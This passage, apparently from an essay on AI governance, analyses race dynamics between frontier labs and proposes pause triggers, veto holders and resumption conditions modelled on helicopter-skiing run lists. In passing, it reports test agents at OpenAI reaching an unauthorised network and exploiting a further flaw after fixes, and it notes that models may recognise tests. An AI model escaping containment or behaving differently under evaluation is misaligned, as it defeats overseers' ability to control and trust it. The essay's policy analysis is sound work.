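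Decker supports Alexander and argues that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risk. The post carries an advertisement from an AI company, though Decker says its views are independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues instead that people who are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. The two camps disagree mainly about how dangerous the rivals are and whether a pause would change their behaviour, and neither camp has measured either of these.

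### What the race models add

The example holds the rival's risk fixed by default. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, that risk can change as rivals compete. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a version in which each competitor has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a competitor down, so the one with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Each competitor gains by cutting safety to get ahead, which pushes the others to do the same.

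Suppose a leading lab has a capability of 0.7 and its rival has 0.4. Each knows the other's strength and cares only about winning safely. The rival can drop all its precautions and score 0.4. To match that score, the leader can keep a safety level of only about 0.3 (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4), so the chance of disaster is about 70%. With a lead of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the leader could keep twice as much safety. This reasoning underlies the view that careful labs need a large lead.

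The same model gives a less familiar result if the leader stops competing. Suppose the leader openly commits to full safety, which lowers its score to −0.3 (0.7 − 1). The rival can now win with any safety level below 0.7. Since the rival also wants to avoid disaster, it will choose a level just below 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. The world is safer even though the weaker competitor wins. The leader has no selfish reason to make this commitment, because it gives up the prize.

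This all depends on the rival slowing down when the pressure eases. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger, or has a third competitor behind it, would keep going.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that, in its model, competitors race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is. A disaster would hurt a lab just as much if a rival caused it, so the size of the disaster gives the lab little reason to let the rival go first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing is in anyone's interest, partly because one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race.

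*To regulate or not* (2019) models a risk that falls only on the player who ignores safety. That describes most skiers fairly well, although they can endanger rescuers and people below them. It doesn't describe a lab, whose mistakes could harm people who never chose the risk and get no share of the profit. Those people are more like the students at Connaught Creek than adults who ski for fun, and Parks Canada took the decision about students away from the people leading the trip.

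### A pause threshold built like a run list

The table turns the main features of a helicopter-skiing company's run list, and the veto that some avalanche professionals use, into a rule for a lab. The right-hand column is an inference, and no lab has adopted all of it.

| Part of the rule | In the mountains | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Weather, snowpack and recent avalanches | An event or a missing safeguard that staff can observe |
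| Decider | Guides in a meeting, before the day's skiing | Someone who does not work on the model or gain from its release |
| Veto | One objection can be enough | Any one of several named people can stop the work |
| Reopening | Not until the next meeting | Not before a fixed date. Until then, new information can only tighten the limits |
| Resuming | A fresh review of the conditions | Conditions written down before the work stops |
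| False stops | Clients ski somewhere else | A number of unnecessary stops that the lab has planned for |

The trigger for a stop should be an event that staff can observe, not a model's score on a test it may recognise. One example is a model reaching a network it was not allowed to reach, which OpenAI's staff observed in May. A monitoring system that is not running is a better trigger, because a model can't hide that by behaving well. Neither trigger would catch a dangerous model that had broken no rules and was fully monitored, so a lab would still need capability tests. It could use their results to add a stop, but not to cancel one.

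An outside decider with a veto would have mattered on 27 June, when the people on call had the facts and judged that the test could go on. Under this rule, the test would have stopped without their having to make that judgement, and someone else would have decided when to restart it.

A stop alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests for about two days in early July and fixed the flaws it had found, but the agents then used another flaw. Munter's abandoned wedge test involved a similar error, in which a sound result in one spot was taken to apply to the whole slope. OpenAI needed a condition for resuming that covered its containment as a whole. Its report states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, so a good condition would have been "No testing until those safeguards also cover the test environment".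 This is much like the live monitoring that AISI required of itself.

How many false stops a lab can tolerate depends on what it stops. Suppose a trigger produces nine false stops for every necessary one, and each lasts six weeks. The lab would lose 54 weeks to false stops for each necessary one. Two six-week stops would use up nearly all of a three-month lead. But halting one series of tests for a few days causes little delay, and the lab can do other work meanwhile. So a lab acting alone should use sensitive triggers for tests and internal use, and reserve long training halts for rarer, clearer signs. An industry-wide rule could use sensitive triggers for training as well, because no lab would fall behind the others.

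People disagree sharply about how harmful a long false stop would be. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping AI too much matters far less than failing to stop it, and that a stop is unlikely to last extremely long by accident. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause could end in a long AI winter because progress depends on investment that would be hard to revive. This second argument has some force against a worldwide halt of unknown length, but very little against a stop of a few days or weeks.

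### Objections from the labs

Labs most often object that rivals would overtake them if they halted. Amodei specifically fears that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This objection is strong against one company halting training for a long time, as the worked example shows, but it barely applies to a rule for halting tests.

A lab that halts training alone need not do so indefinitely either. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab stop work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. This limit would cap the ground lost to a rival, which does the most damage in the example. The pause would also test whether rivals respond. According to Mowshowitz, Irving has argued elsewhere that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because one lab's stopping makes it easier for others to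 stop. Irving adds that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded in August but was less sure than before.

The lab would need to define the condition for resuming as carefully as the trigger for pausing. Irving notes that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence, and "the others have not followed" is ambiguous if a rival announces a partial slowdown. A fixed date would be clearer. For example, the lab could resume after eight weeks unless a named rival has publicly stopped a comparable training run.

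Anthropic's complaint that it could not measure its thresholds applies more to rules about what a model can do than to rules about events and safeguards. Any decision to block a model will still require some judgement, and Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research. Applying such a cap would not require judging whether a particular model is dangerous. It is a blunt rule, like keeping to slopes under 30 degrees, and would stop a lot of harmless work.

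Labs also have reason not to promise more than they will do, as Williams and Freund argued about Anthropic's pause commitment. It would therefore make sense for them to start with stops small enough that they would carry them out, and to publish each one. A record of kept promises about tests would give outsiders some reason to believe a later promise about training.

An outside decider with no stake in a release also has no stake in the lab's lead, and might order a long halt when the rival's risk was 20% and the halt would make matters worse. A guide who closes a run doesn't have to work out who will ski it instead. Someone deciding on a long halt in training would have to work out who would go ahead instead, and would need information about rivals that Anthropic admits it often lacks. A government body that could inspect several labs would be better placed to get that information, and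 could halt more than one lab at a time.
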